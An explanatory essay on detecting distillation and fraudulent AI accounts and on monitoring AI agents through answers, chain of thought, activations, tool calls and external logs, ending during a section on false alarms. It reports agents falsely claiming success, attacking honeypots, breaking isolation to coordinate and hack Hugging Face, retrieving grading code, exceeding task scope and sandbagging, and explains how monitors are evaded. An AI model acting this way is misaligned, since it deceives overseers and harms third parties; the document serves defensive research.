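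Lawfare reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said in February 2026 that they had been targets of distillation attacks. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns that it attributes to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Together, the campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

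One prompt that Anthropic gives as typical is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Any business might send that, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all directed at the same narrow skill. The DeepSeek accounts also shared payment methods and had identical usage patterns and coordinated timing. So the content of the prompts was still useful, but only after Anthropic had combined it across accounts.

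In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab of running a distillation campaign against Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that it involved nearly 25,000 accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges, and eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates it from 22 April to 5 June. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match, so volume per account would have been a weak feature for detecting the campaign.

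On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the advisory's warning signs, including similar registration and payment details across accounts, and new accounts that reach maximum use immediately. Some of these features would be much harder for a distiller to change than others.

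| Feature | What a distiller gives up by changing it |
|---|---|
| Identifying details attached to requests | Very little, once software removes them |
| Timing coordinated across accounts | Some speed |
| Shared payment and registration details | The savings from setting up accounts in bulk |
| Maximum use from the first day | Weeks of access that the distiller pays for but barely uses |
| Many answers about one narrow skill | The training data itself |

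Anthropic relied on the details attached to requests to attribute all three campaigns, and traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. By September, the agencies listed automatic removal of such details as one of the distillers' tactics. It isn't clear whether Anthropic's disclosure prompted this, but these details are easy to change, so designers shouldn't expect them to remain useful.

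Making new accounts wait before they can use the service heavily would cost distillers more. If 25,000 accounts pay $20 a month each, a month's delay costs $500,000. That would deter most fraudsters, but an AI company might consider it affordable. It is about 9% of the $5.6 million widely quoted as the cost of training DeepSeek-V3, a figure the agencies call misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data. The delay would also affect the many honest customers who want to use a new subscription heavily on the day they buy it.

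The feature that distillation can least do without is a large number of useful answers. Distillers can still hide the total by dividing their requests among accounts. Anthropic describes one reseller's network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Mixing lowers the share of requests that are suspicious, so a monitor should count suspicious requests rather than measure their share. It also has to add them up across the whole network, which requires finding the links between the accounts.

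Facebook had already used links between accounts to find fakes. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu et al., 2021) describes a system that judges an account partly by the properties and behaviour of the accounts around it, including friends of friends. The owner of a fake account can edit its profile in seconds but has little control over who its friends know or how they behave. The researchers trained the system first on many rough automatic labels and then on a small number of careful human ones, which is useful for any operator that rarely learns whether a case was really misuse. They estimated that the system reduced the number of abusive accounts on Facebook by 27% beyond what existing methods had achieved.

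An AI provider has less information than Facebook about how its accounts are connected. Its customers don't befriend one another, so it has to link accounts through payment cards, devices and network addresses. A long-standing circle of friends on Facebook can be evidence that a user is genuine, but an honest customer of an AI service may have no links to other accounts, or may be linked to them only by an employer's card. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that distillers also spread their requests over several companies' models, cloud platforms and resellers. Each provider therefore sees only part of the network. Anthropic and the agencies both want providers to share what they find.

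Honest customers can produce the same volume pattern. A company testing models on a benchmark may send thousands of similar questions about one skill, and SecureWorld notes that such customers are hard to distinguish from distillers. Mistaking one for the other matters more because the agencies recommend giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. Secrecy makes it harder for a distiller to learn what triggered the monitor, but a wrongly flagged customer also gets worse answers without being told, and so has no reason to complain.

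### The price of someone else's identity

AI companies have responded to fraudulent accounts partly by asking for more proof of identity. After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people had most often exploited to create fraudulent accounts. It also checks some users' photo IDs and live selfies.

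ChinaTalk's *How to buy cheap Claude tokens in China* reports that people in China can usually buy access to Claude at 10% of the official price, even though Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access there. They go through "transfer stations", servers abroad that pass their requests to Anthropic. It also describes how services have appeared to get past each new check. Phone verification led to farms of phone numbers, and live selfies led to operations that collect people's biometric data. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cautions that this account rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence.

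The resellers' 90% discount doesn't reveal how much they spend on passing a selfie check, so we can't conclude from it that identity checks are nearly worthless. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* explains that the sellers keep prices low by using stolen credentials, secretly substituting other models, and selling their customers' prompts and answers as training data.

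That cost also depends on how long the account lasts after the check. Suppose, with invented prices, that a reseller pays someone $50 to verify an account. If the account supplies $1,000 worth of use before the provider bans it, the check adds 5% to the reseller's costs. If the ban comes after $100 worth of use, the check adds 50%. Features that can't stop an adversary from opening an account can still make the identity check more effective by helping the provider ban the account sooner.

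An identity check can establish who someone is without revealing what they intend to do. Someone who rents out their identity, for example, is a real person with a genuine document. In *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones*, Singal (2026) reports research by the identity company Socure suggesting that fraudsters increasingly exploit genuine identities and that AI is drawing more consumers into fraud. Socure sells fraud protection, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the limits of identity checks don't depend on its figures.

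Identity verification may help mainly by making bans harder to escape. Someone banned under their own name can't easily return with the same passport, whereas an anonymous user can return the same day. Rented identities weaken this benefit, because the provider bans the person who took the selfie and the reseller hires someone else. A provider that recognises the reseller's devices or payment details can ban the reseller instead.

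A thief can skip the check by taking over an account that has already passed it. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes criminals who hijack AI accounts and exploit free trial credits to resell access.

A hijacked account keeps its good record, but a provider can compare its current use with its past use. Suppose the owner sends 40 requests a day. A thief who wants to sell 4,000 a day can raise the account's use a hundredfold, which the provider should notice, or buy a hundred accounts and keep each at its usual level. At $10 a login, staying unnoticed would cost $1,000 instead of $10. The comparison works less well against someone who needs only a few requests, for example to get help with one attack. Honest customers' use can also jump when they launch a product, so asking the owner to sign in again is a better first response than a ban.

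### Verified access to cyber capabilities

Providers can also use identity to decide which users may do more with a model. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, as a limited preview within Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted defenders. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the model is more permissive about security requests, but its users face stricter verification and monitoring.

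This arrangement gives honest users a reason to go through verification. A penetration tester, who breaks into clients' systems with their permission, benefits greatly from fewer refusals and can usually prove who employs them. But a criminal also gains more from a verified account than from an ordinary one, so the programme has to raise the cost of faking verification by more than it raises the account's value to a criminal.

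The obvious way around the check is to steal a verified account, and OpenAI has tried to make that harder. Individuals who use the most cyber-focused models must turn on Advanced Account Security. An organisation can instead state that its staff sign in through a system that resists phishing. Unless OpenAI checks, a false statement is as easy to make as a true one, and one careless organisation could let a thief use a trusted account.

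The programme also depends on what OpenAI can observe after granting access. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports that when OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier model in the programme, it indicated that it might limit access through outside platforms where it has less direct visibility into the user, the environment or the purpose of a request. On such a platform, OpenAI might know that a customer had passed the check but not who was sending the requests.

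## Which of its own properties an AI agent can change

An AI agent has no passport or payment history of its own, so the designer of a monitor has to ask whether the agent can change a feature at all and, if so, how much of its task or hidden aim it gives up by doing so. The answers differ considerably across the five kinds of feature a monitor might use.

| Feature | Can the agent change it? | What the agent gives up | Who can read it |
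|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Yes | Almost nothing | Everyone involved |
| Chain of thought | To a growing extent | Performance on tasks that need written reasoning | The model's developer (customers may get only a summary) |
| Activations | Barely, in tests so far | Unknown | Whoever runs the model |
| Actions | Yes | The harm, if it depends on that action | Whoever runs the tools |
| Records on other systems | Only by gaining access to them | Time, and the risk of exposure | Whoever keeps the records |

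### Final answers

An agent can write "all tests passed" as easily after a failure as after a success. OpenAI measured false reports of this kind in GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model in July 2026, and in its successor, GPT-6 Astra. In one test, OpenAI gave the models tasks that normally need a web search, along with a broken search tool, and counted the final messages that didn't admit the tool was broken. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol left this out ten times as often as Astra. In programming tasks chosen to elicit dishonest reports, Sol made misleading statements four times as often as Astra.

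An operator can catch many of an agent's false statements about its actions without judging how honest they sound. If the final message describes a search but the search tool's log has no entry for it, the message is false. An agent can easily write that it did something, just as a user can easily claim to have permission, so the final message is weak evidence until someone compares it with a record.

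Some hidden aims leave no record to compare. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), from the research group FAR.AI, describes a model trained to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question. The model denied having any hidden goal, even under aggressive questioning. Counting words across many subjects would have exposed the habit, but nobody would have known which word to count.

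### Why hard problems leave written reasoning

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which produce text one token at a time and pass each token through a fixed number of layers. When each step of a calculation depends on the one before, the model can therefore finish only a limited number of steps before it must write down an intermediate result and read it back. Suppose one pass through the layers allows 50 such steps and a problem needs 1,000. The model then needs 20 passes, so its written reasoning must contain at least 19 intermediate results.

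*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why reading a model's chain of thought works. Models can do only a limited number of reasoning steps without writing them down, and they struggled to suppress information even when instructed to. The limit on steps makes written reasoning a little like an index, a signal that can't be faked, because a model that leaves out its working can't solve a problem that needs more steps. But the limit only guarantees that the working is somewhere in the text, and a reader may not recognise it.

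A separate protection comes from how developers train models. *An Alien Mind*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), explains that a model has no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning if training rewards only the outcome and never grades the reasoning. This is the opposite of training a model against its monitor. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to preserve this arrangement. This protection is weaker than the limit on steps, because a model with no incentive to hide something may still be able to hide it.

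Monitoring a model's written reasoning gives weaker protection on easy tasks. If a harmful step fits into a single forward pass, the model can take it without writing out any reasoning first, and its performance doesn't suffer. Deleting the wrong folder, for example, takes very little reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by researchers at several AI companies and institutes, recommended this kind of monitoring but warned that it may be fragile.

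The difficulty at which a model needs to write out its reasoning also changes from one model to the next. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models solve competition mathematics problems without reasoning first. It expressed the result as a time horizon, which is how many minutes a human needs for problems that the model solves half the time. OpenAI reports horizons of 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. Even if Astra's true horizon is half as long, it no longer needs to write out its reasoning for many problems where Sol did.

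### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's controllability test has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lower-case letters or avoid certain words. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results for reasoning chains of about 5,000 tokens, and the Astra card reports results for shorter chains. AISI ran its own test.

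| Measurement | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of 750–1,250 tokens that comply | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Chains of about 5,000 tokens that comply | 0.4% | 1.3% | – |
| Samples that comply in AISI's test | – | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon without reasoning | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The tests use different questions, so figures can be compared within a row but not between rows. Controllability increased from one flagship to the next in all three tests. OpenAI and AISI both found that longer reasoning is harder to control, as one would expect if the model uses the reasoning text to reach its answer. GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model released alongside Sol, was about as hard to control as earlier models, so models released together can need separate estimates.

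Controllability can vary separately from monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell from the available evidence what the model did, whether or not the model is trying to hide it. For example, Sol was more controllable than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI found their chains of thought similarly monitorable.

OpenAI measures monitorability by having one model do a task and a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what the first did. In some tests, the question is whether a planted hint influenced the first model's answer. In others, it is which steps the model took or whether it cheated in its code. The score is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of positive cases and clears 95% of negative ones scores 0.76, and one that flags every case scores zero because it clears no negative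 cases.

On these tests, monitors that read only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, which left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared chains of equal length, but it didn't always close. In one test, a patient's opinion swayed Astra's medical answers, but Astra's reasoning read as if it had reached the conclusion independently.

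Monitors that read only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol. In some tests, this was because Astra's answers were more open about what had influenced them. In another, it was because Astra hid a harmful step less well than Sol did. Monitors that read the reasoning, alone or with the actions, still generally did better than those that didn't.

That ranking changed when OpenAI told the models to secretly sabotage simulated company systems. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only its reasoning. Monitors that saw its actions caught considerably more, and one that OpenAI built for this test and gave the full record missed almost nothing. Reasoning is therefore a good feature to monitor until an agent tries to disguise it, after which actions are more reliable. The same difference exists between wording and account features that are hard to fake.

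### The search for hidden codes

A model might in principle hide its working inside text about something else, so that a long chain of thought looked innocent. OpenAI tested this with the same kind of secret mathematical puzzles on which GPT-6 Sol did badly, choosing ones that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. GPT-5.6 Sol also did badly on these, but Astra solved them. A monitor that saw the full record and looked for unrelated mathematics detected the work every time.

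OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra says that the company has seen no evidence of such codes, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to misconduct that takes little reasoning. The inference is reasonable, but the limit depends on how much reasoning a model can do without writing anything down. If a model can do eight times as much, far more misconduct falls within that limit. Failing to find a code is also weaker evidence if the model had no practice at inventing one, and a single set of puzzles can't show whether training could teach it to.

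### Why the next model may be harder to monitor

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined how stages of development affect a model's controllability and its ability to work without written reasoning. Lower perplexity and some changes of architecture increased what models could do without written reasoning. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a model that typically gives the correct next token a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models could both increase controllability.

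draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with more ability to work silently. The post also cites a news report that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that sends its working through the same layers several times before producing each token. In the invented example above, four loops would allow 200 steps instead of 50, and the 1,000-step problem would leave 4 written results instead of 19.

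OpenAI found that controllability rose in Astra, especially during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly grade the reasoning directly, and quite confident that architecture doesn't explain the rise. It was still looking for the cause when it released the model. Pachocki adds that agents now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise, so the boundary that once protected the reasoning from supervision is blurring.

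Developers lower perplexity because it makes models better at nearly everything. Ordinary progress can therefore make a feature easier to manipulate, even when no adversary is working toward that. In March 2026 OpenAI found that the reasoning models of the time struggled to control their chains of thought. Astra overturned that finding about six months later, so designers should treat the difficulty of manipulating a feature as unknown for a new model until someone has measured it.

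An outdated estimate of how hard a feature is to fake can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal programming tasks with Sol and Astra and found 73 cases of serious misbehaviour for Sol and 34 for Astra. But it identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, and Astra's reveals less. If Astra's chain of thought revealed half as much as Sol's, its 34 cases would be equivalent to 68 for Sol, and the improvement would almost disappear. Astra also did better on tests that measured actions, so it probably behaves better than Sol, though perhaps not by a factor of two.

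The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If half of a model's answers are unsafe, reasoning that always shows which ones provides one bit of information about safety, while reasoning that is identical for safe and unsafe answers provides none.

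The method needs no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. Monitorability improved in all three test models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative, but nobody has yet shown that the method would restore what Astra lost. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

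### Reading activations instead of text

A model converts each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and each layer changes the list. These numbers are the model's activations. To build a probe, a designer runs the model on examples that people have labelled, such as honest and deceptive statements, and records the activations at one layer. The designer then fits a weight to each number so that the weighted sum separates the two groups.

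A monitor that reads only three activations might give them weights of 2, −1 and 0.5. If a new statement produces activations of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6, the weighted sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.7. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−1.7), turns this into a score of about 85%. The designer then sets the alarm threshold according to how many false positives the operator can handle.

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) explains why researchers expected probes to be harder to fool than text monitors. A model can evade a text monitor by writing innocent text, but to evade a probe it would have to control what its internal representations encode. It also needs those representations to do its work, so distorting them might harm its performance. In the paper's own tests, a few of the open models showed slight control over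 their activations, but none learned to lower a safety monitor's score. The paper also cites earlier work in which further training taught models to evade such monitors.

The models in these tests had between 9 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the largest commercial models may also be better at changing the properties tested. Models' ability to control their chain of thought has risen rapidly, which is a good reason to repeat the tests on the largest ones.

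A probe also learns only what its examples have in common. If they all come from models instructed to lie, the probe may respond to the instruction and miss a model that deceives without being told to. It may also flag a model that is writing a novel about a swindler. The designer can check for false alarms on fiction by including it among the harmless examples. Checking whether the probe misses uninstructed deception is harder because nobody has a large collection of confirmed cases.

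AI companies already use probes to screen for harmful output, and the probes OpenAI added for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra can also stop an unsafe answer midway. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers are making progress on translating a model's internal activity into text, and that Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Pachocki also sees value in combining activations with the chain of thought.

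Most companies that use AI agents can't read activations, because the model runs on someone else's computers. They may not see much of the reasoning either. When AISI tested Astra through the service OpenAI offers its customers, even the summaries of the reasoning were often missing, with up to 80% missing on long simulated cyber tasks. These companies have to rely mainly on what the agent does.

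### Harms that need a visible step

An agent affects the outside world only through its outputs and the tools it calls. To leak a customer database, it has to send the data somewhere. To give itself more access, it has to change a permission or use someone else's password. The operator's software carries out each call and can log or block it first. The agent can avoid detection by not making the call, but then it can't do the harm, so these actions are conserved features, like the malicious link in a spam message.

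Most tool calls don't clearly show whether an agent is misbehaving, but a designer can create situations where they do. A honeypot is a system that looks valuable but has no legitimate use, so almost any agent that attacks it is misbehaving. OpenAI placed honeypots beside some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, to see whether models that kept failing would attack the surrounding system for the answer. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of its assigned problems legitimately. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack, a monitor with access to the full record caught every successful attempt.

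In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how well monitors work when they see only an agent's inputs and outputs. They removed the chain of thought because it may be unfaithful, illegible or unavailable. Each monitor was a prompted language model that read the user's request, the agent's tool calls and the tools' outputs, then scored the run from 1 to 10 for suspicion.

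Real cases of scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues a goal its users would reject, are rare, so the researchers had language models write 2,000 example runs, half of them harmful. They used these to choose the best monitors from 45 combinations of prompt and model. They then tested those monitors on 7,500 runs in which agents based on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked in five more realistic settings, such as managing cloud servers or handling email. In half of the runs, the agent also had a secret harmful task, such as forwarding confidential messages. The researchers used automatic checks to find and discard the roughly 49% of harmful attempts that failed.

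Storf and colleagues scored each monitor by its average detection rate across all false positive rates from 0 to 20%. A perfect monitor would score 1, and guessing would score 0.1. The monitors they chose using their two sets of invented examples scored 0.853 and 0.866. More elaborate tuning seldom helped and sometimes made the monitors worse. A monitor tuned on 1,000 runs from the realistic settings scored only 0.81, so unrealistic training examples probably weren't the main obstacle. They suspect a broader limit on what monitors can learn from the outside.

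An average detection rate of about 86% is encouraging for monitors that never see the agent's reasoning. But that average includes results at false positive rates that few operators could tolerate. With 100,000 harmless runs a day, a 20% false positive rate produces 20,000 false alarms, and even a 1% rate produces 1,000. Detection at the 1% rate can't be better than at 20%, and it may be much worse. The harmful tasks were also blatant and the harmless runs were ordinary assignments, whereas real work includes accidents and overeager agents that can look much like sabotage.

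The successful monitors often relied on needlessly complicated code, tool use that didn't match what the agent told the user, and occasional comments that revealed what the agent was doing. An agent can easily leave out such comments, but a mismatch between its report and its tool calls is harder to remove, because the agent would have to admit the harmful call or not make it.

### Records the agent cannot write to

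In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack.

Different records can support different parts of such an account. The agents wrote the messages on the board, so any single message could be false. But the fact that they exchanged messages at all proved that the isolation had failed. Whether an agent took part in the attack depends on its connections and commands. The operator can log these as they leave its network, and the victim can log them as they arrive, so an agent would have to alter both sets of logs to erase the evidence of its part.

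Motive is harder to establish from outside. METR judged that the agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answer keys. Logs can show which files an agent opened, but an agent curious about the scoring might open the same files as one looking for the answers. To tell them apart, an investigator needs what the agents wrote in their reasoning or to one another, even though they could have written something else.

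The incident also shows how hard it is to keep a record out of an agent's reach. On 19 July, according to OpenAI as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents built on others' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. An agent with such access might be able to edit a log on the same machine. The operator should therefore copy each entry at once to a separate system that accepts additions but no changes, and keep that system's passwords off any machine the agent could reach. An intruder might still stop new entries from arriving, so the operator should also check when a busy agent's log suddenly stops.

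A record can be genuine and still identify the wrong party. In one of OpenAI's replayed tasks, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The model found a secret token in a service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. Slack would presumably have logged the service as the reader, just as an AI provider logs a thief's requests under the customer whose API key was stolen. Logging the agent's tool calls as well would show who had used the token.

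After the incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all internal uses of Astra where it can call tools, with alerts that summon staff who can stop the work. In tests where Astra was instructed to carry out sabotage, it sometimes avoided triggering the most urgent alert.

OpenAI also studied whether its models seek out other agents. On problems very similar to those in the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about other agents and how to contact them in 43% of a sample of runs, compared with under 4% for Astra. That drop is hard to interpret because Astra writes down less of its reasoning. OpenAI got firmer evidence from a test of actions, which put agents in a simulated setting with a message board that contained instructions to misbehave, for instance by disclosing private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in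 27% and never followed the instructions.

### When no action looks unusual

The same command can be authorised in one job and forbidden in another. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. To distinguish an attack on an assigned target from one on a stranger's system, a monitor would need the instructions, which are content, as well as the network traffic.

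The chain of thought helped here as well, because a log of commands alone would not have shown whether Astra had misunderstood the scope of the exercise. In a group of runs that AISI considered more likely to go out of bounds, Astra always considered the scope in its reasoning and often went beyond it anyway. However, it also frequently reasoned that the environment might be simulated, so it is unclear how Astra would behave if it believed the targets were real.

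Harmful runs that look like good work are the hardest to catch. Storf and colleagues found that their monitors often missed harmful actions that came with a plausible technical justification. An agent may also do harm by leaving something out, such as a warning it should have given, and then there is no harmful tool call to detect.

Test performance is an extreme case of a property a model can change, because the model can underperform deliberately. When OpenAI told Sol and Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did this covertly. Each extra wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. On 400 questions, a fall of 16 percentage points is far too large to be chance, so an evaluator who already knew the model's true ability would notice the low total. But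 evaluators usually learn a new model's ability from the test itself.

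## Testing the monitor and counting its cost to honest users

A model can fail a test on purpose, and a monitor can do well on one because nobody tried hard to evade it. Calling a feature costly to fake predicts what will happen when adversaries do try, so a fair test has to let them try and record the resources they use.

### Detection against budget

Suppose a provider hires teams of testers and gives them a harmful task and a price list for accounts, cards and logins. Each team can spend up to a fixed amount to get the task past the monitor. The provider repeats the test with larger budgets and records how often the monitor catches the teams each time. The table gives invented results for two monitors, one based on wording and one based on account records.

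| Adversary's budget | Caught by wording | Caught by account records |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 90% | 70% |
| $50 | 30% | 65% |
| $500 | 20% | 50% |
| $5,000 | 20% | 10% |

The wording monitor would do better in a test that gave testers no budget for evasion, and it is the right choice against people who never adapt. When testers will spend $500, the records monitor catches more than twice as many of them as the wording monitor does. At $5,000 the wording monitor is ahead again, because some testers had to ask for things they couldn't disguise.

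If a feature is costly to fake, detection stays high until the budget for faking it is large. The provider can measure how much one feature contributes by running the test with and without it. For example, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's monitors caught 80% of cases on average when they could read an agent's reasoning and 52% when they couldn't.

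The curve should show the best attack that any team found at each budget, since criminals copy and sell methods that work. Testers should also list what they bought, so that if the price of an old account falls from $30 to $10, the provider can recalculate the curve without hiring testers again. The result will be somewhat optimistic, because testers facing the new prices might have bought different things. A new AI model calls for a new test even when the adversaries are people, because it may help them find attacks that nobody had priced.

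The number of attempts is also part of an attacker's budget, and OpenAI already reports some results by number of attempts. In one of its tests, attackers adapt over several messages to jailbreak a model, which means getting help that it should refuse. The model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. They estimated the chance of at least one successful attack within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, it was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

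By contrast, OpenAI summarises its cyber jailbreak tests with a single refusal rate for each model, 91.5% for Astra and 59% for Sol. Astra's figure could mean that 8.5% of the prompts always work, so anyone who learns one of them succeeds every time. It could also mean that every prompt works 8.5% of the time, so someone who tries 20 times has an 83% chance of at least one success. A curve of success rate against number of attempts would help distinguish these cases.

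These tests measure models' refusals, but the format works just as well for monitors, especially if the provider converts the number of attempts into a dollar cost. If it bans each account after five failed attempts, 15 attempts take three accounts, which cost $30 at $10 each or $180 at $60 each. An account feature that is costly to fake can therefore make a content filter more expensive to beat, even if the filter itself hasn't improved.

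Anthropic has, in effect, published two points on such a curve. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic tested its training monitors on known reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a model reward without doing the task properly. The monitors reliably detected about 90%. When a model could revise its attempts repeatedly, about 40% of the tested hacks fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically adversarial, and it may be, but a designer still learns more from both results than from the first alone.

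The choice of test attacks matters as much as the budget. If a provider builds a monitor on 1,000 known attacks and tests it on 200 more from the same collection, the test attacks will closely resemble the ones used to build it. A better test leaves out a whole kind of attack, for instance by building on new accounts with virtual cards and testing on stolen API keys, and then repeats this with a different kind left out. OpenAI did something similar with its fixed sets of jailbreaks, where half the prompts came from an attacker model that had produced no training data. Its adaptive attackers were also new to Astra and quite different from those used in training, and Astra still resisted them better than earlier models did. But a held-out kind of attack stops being a fair test once the team starts adjusting the monitor to do better on it.

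### Synthetic attacks on internal agents

Companies that monitor their own AI agents have few real attacks to test their monitors on. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a review from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines how they test their monitors instead. In offline monitoring, a monitor reads the transcript of an agent's actions afterwards, and people examine whatever it flags. OpenAI and Anthropic test this with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the harmful actions a misaligned AI might take, and check whether the monitor flags them.

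GovAI knew of no other companies that had published anything about their offline monitoring, and it concluded that outsiders couldn't judge how well either company's system worked overall. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, and Charnock and colleagues put the rate above 80%. But later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it, and Anthropic doesn't report how often this happens. It has also said it hasn't extensively evaluated the summaries and human review that follow. If the monitor flags 80% of attacks, the filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of what reaches them, the company acts on only 51% of attacks.

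OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. If there were 100 incidents and employees noticed the ten most blatant, a monitor that caught only those ten would have the same perfect record.

A very small share of traffic can contain most of the risk, so knowing what share a company monitors isn't enough either. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic. But its chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on the cybersecurity evaluations in which its agents broke into Hugging Face.

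GovAI wants companies to publish the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. Outsiders could multiply the first three figures to estimate the overall detection rate. With 99% coverage, 70% reaching review and 90% of those escalated, it would be about 62%. GovAI also recommends that synthetic attacks resemble real ones, which is the hardest recommendation to meet because nobody has many real attacks to compare them with. A company could make its figures more useful by showing how they change as the simulated agent tries harder to avoid detection.

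OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists a wider range of tests: recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers attack the system. Recorded incidents are realistic but include only what somebody noticed. Audits can find the rest if auditors also read transcripts that no monitor flagged.

Outside testers can find problems that don't show up in a company's own figures. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitors and found that the monitors missed some agent traffic and that simple attacks reliably got past them. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because monitoring systems change too quickly for a single assessment to stay informative.

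### When most alarms are false

A monitor can catch nearly every adversary even when almost everyone it flags is honest. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of them malicious, and the monitor catches 90 of those 100.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |

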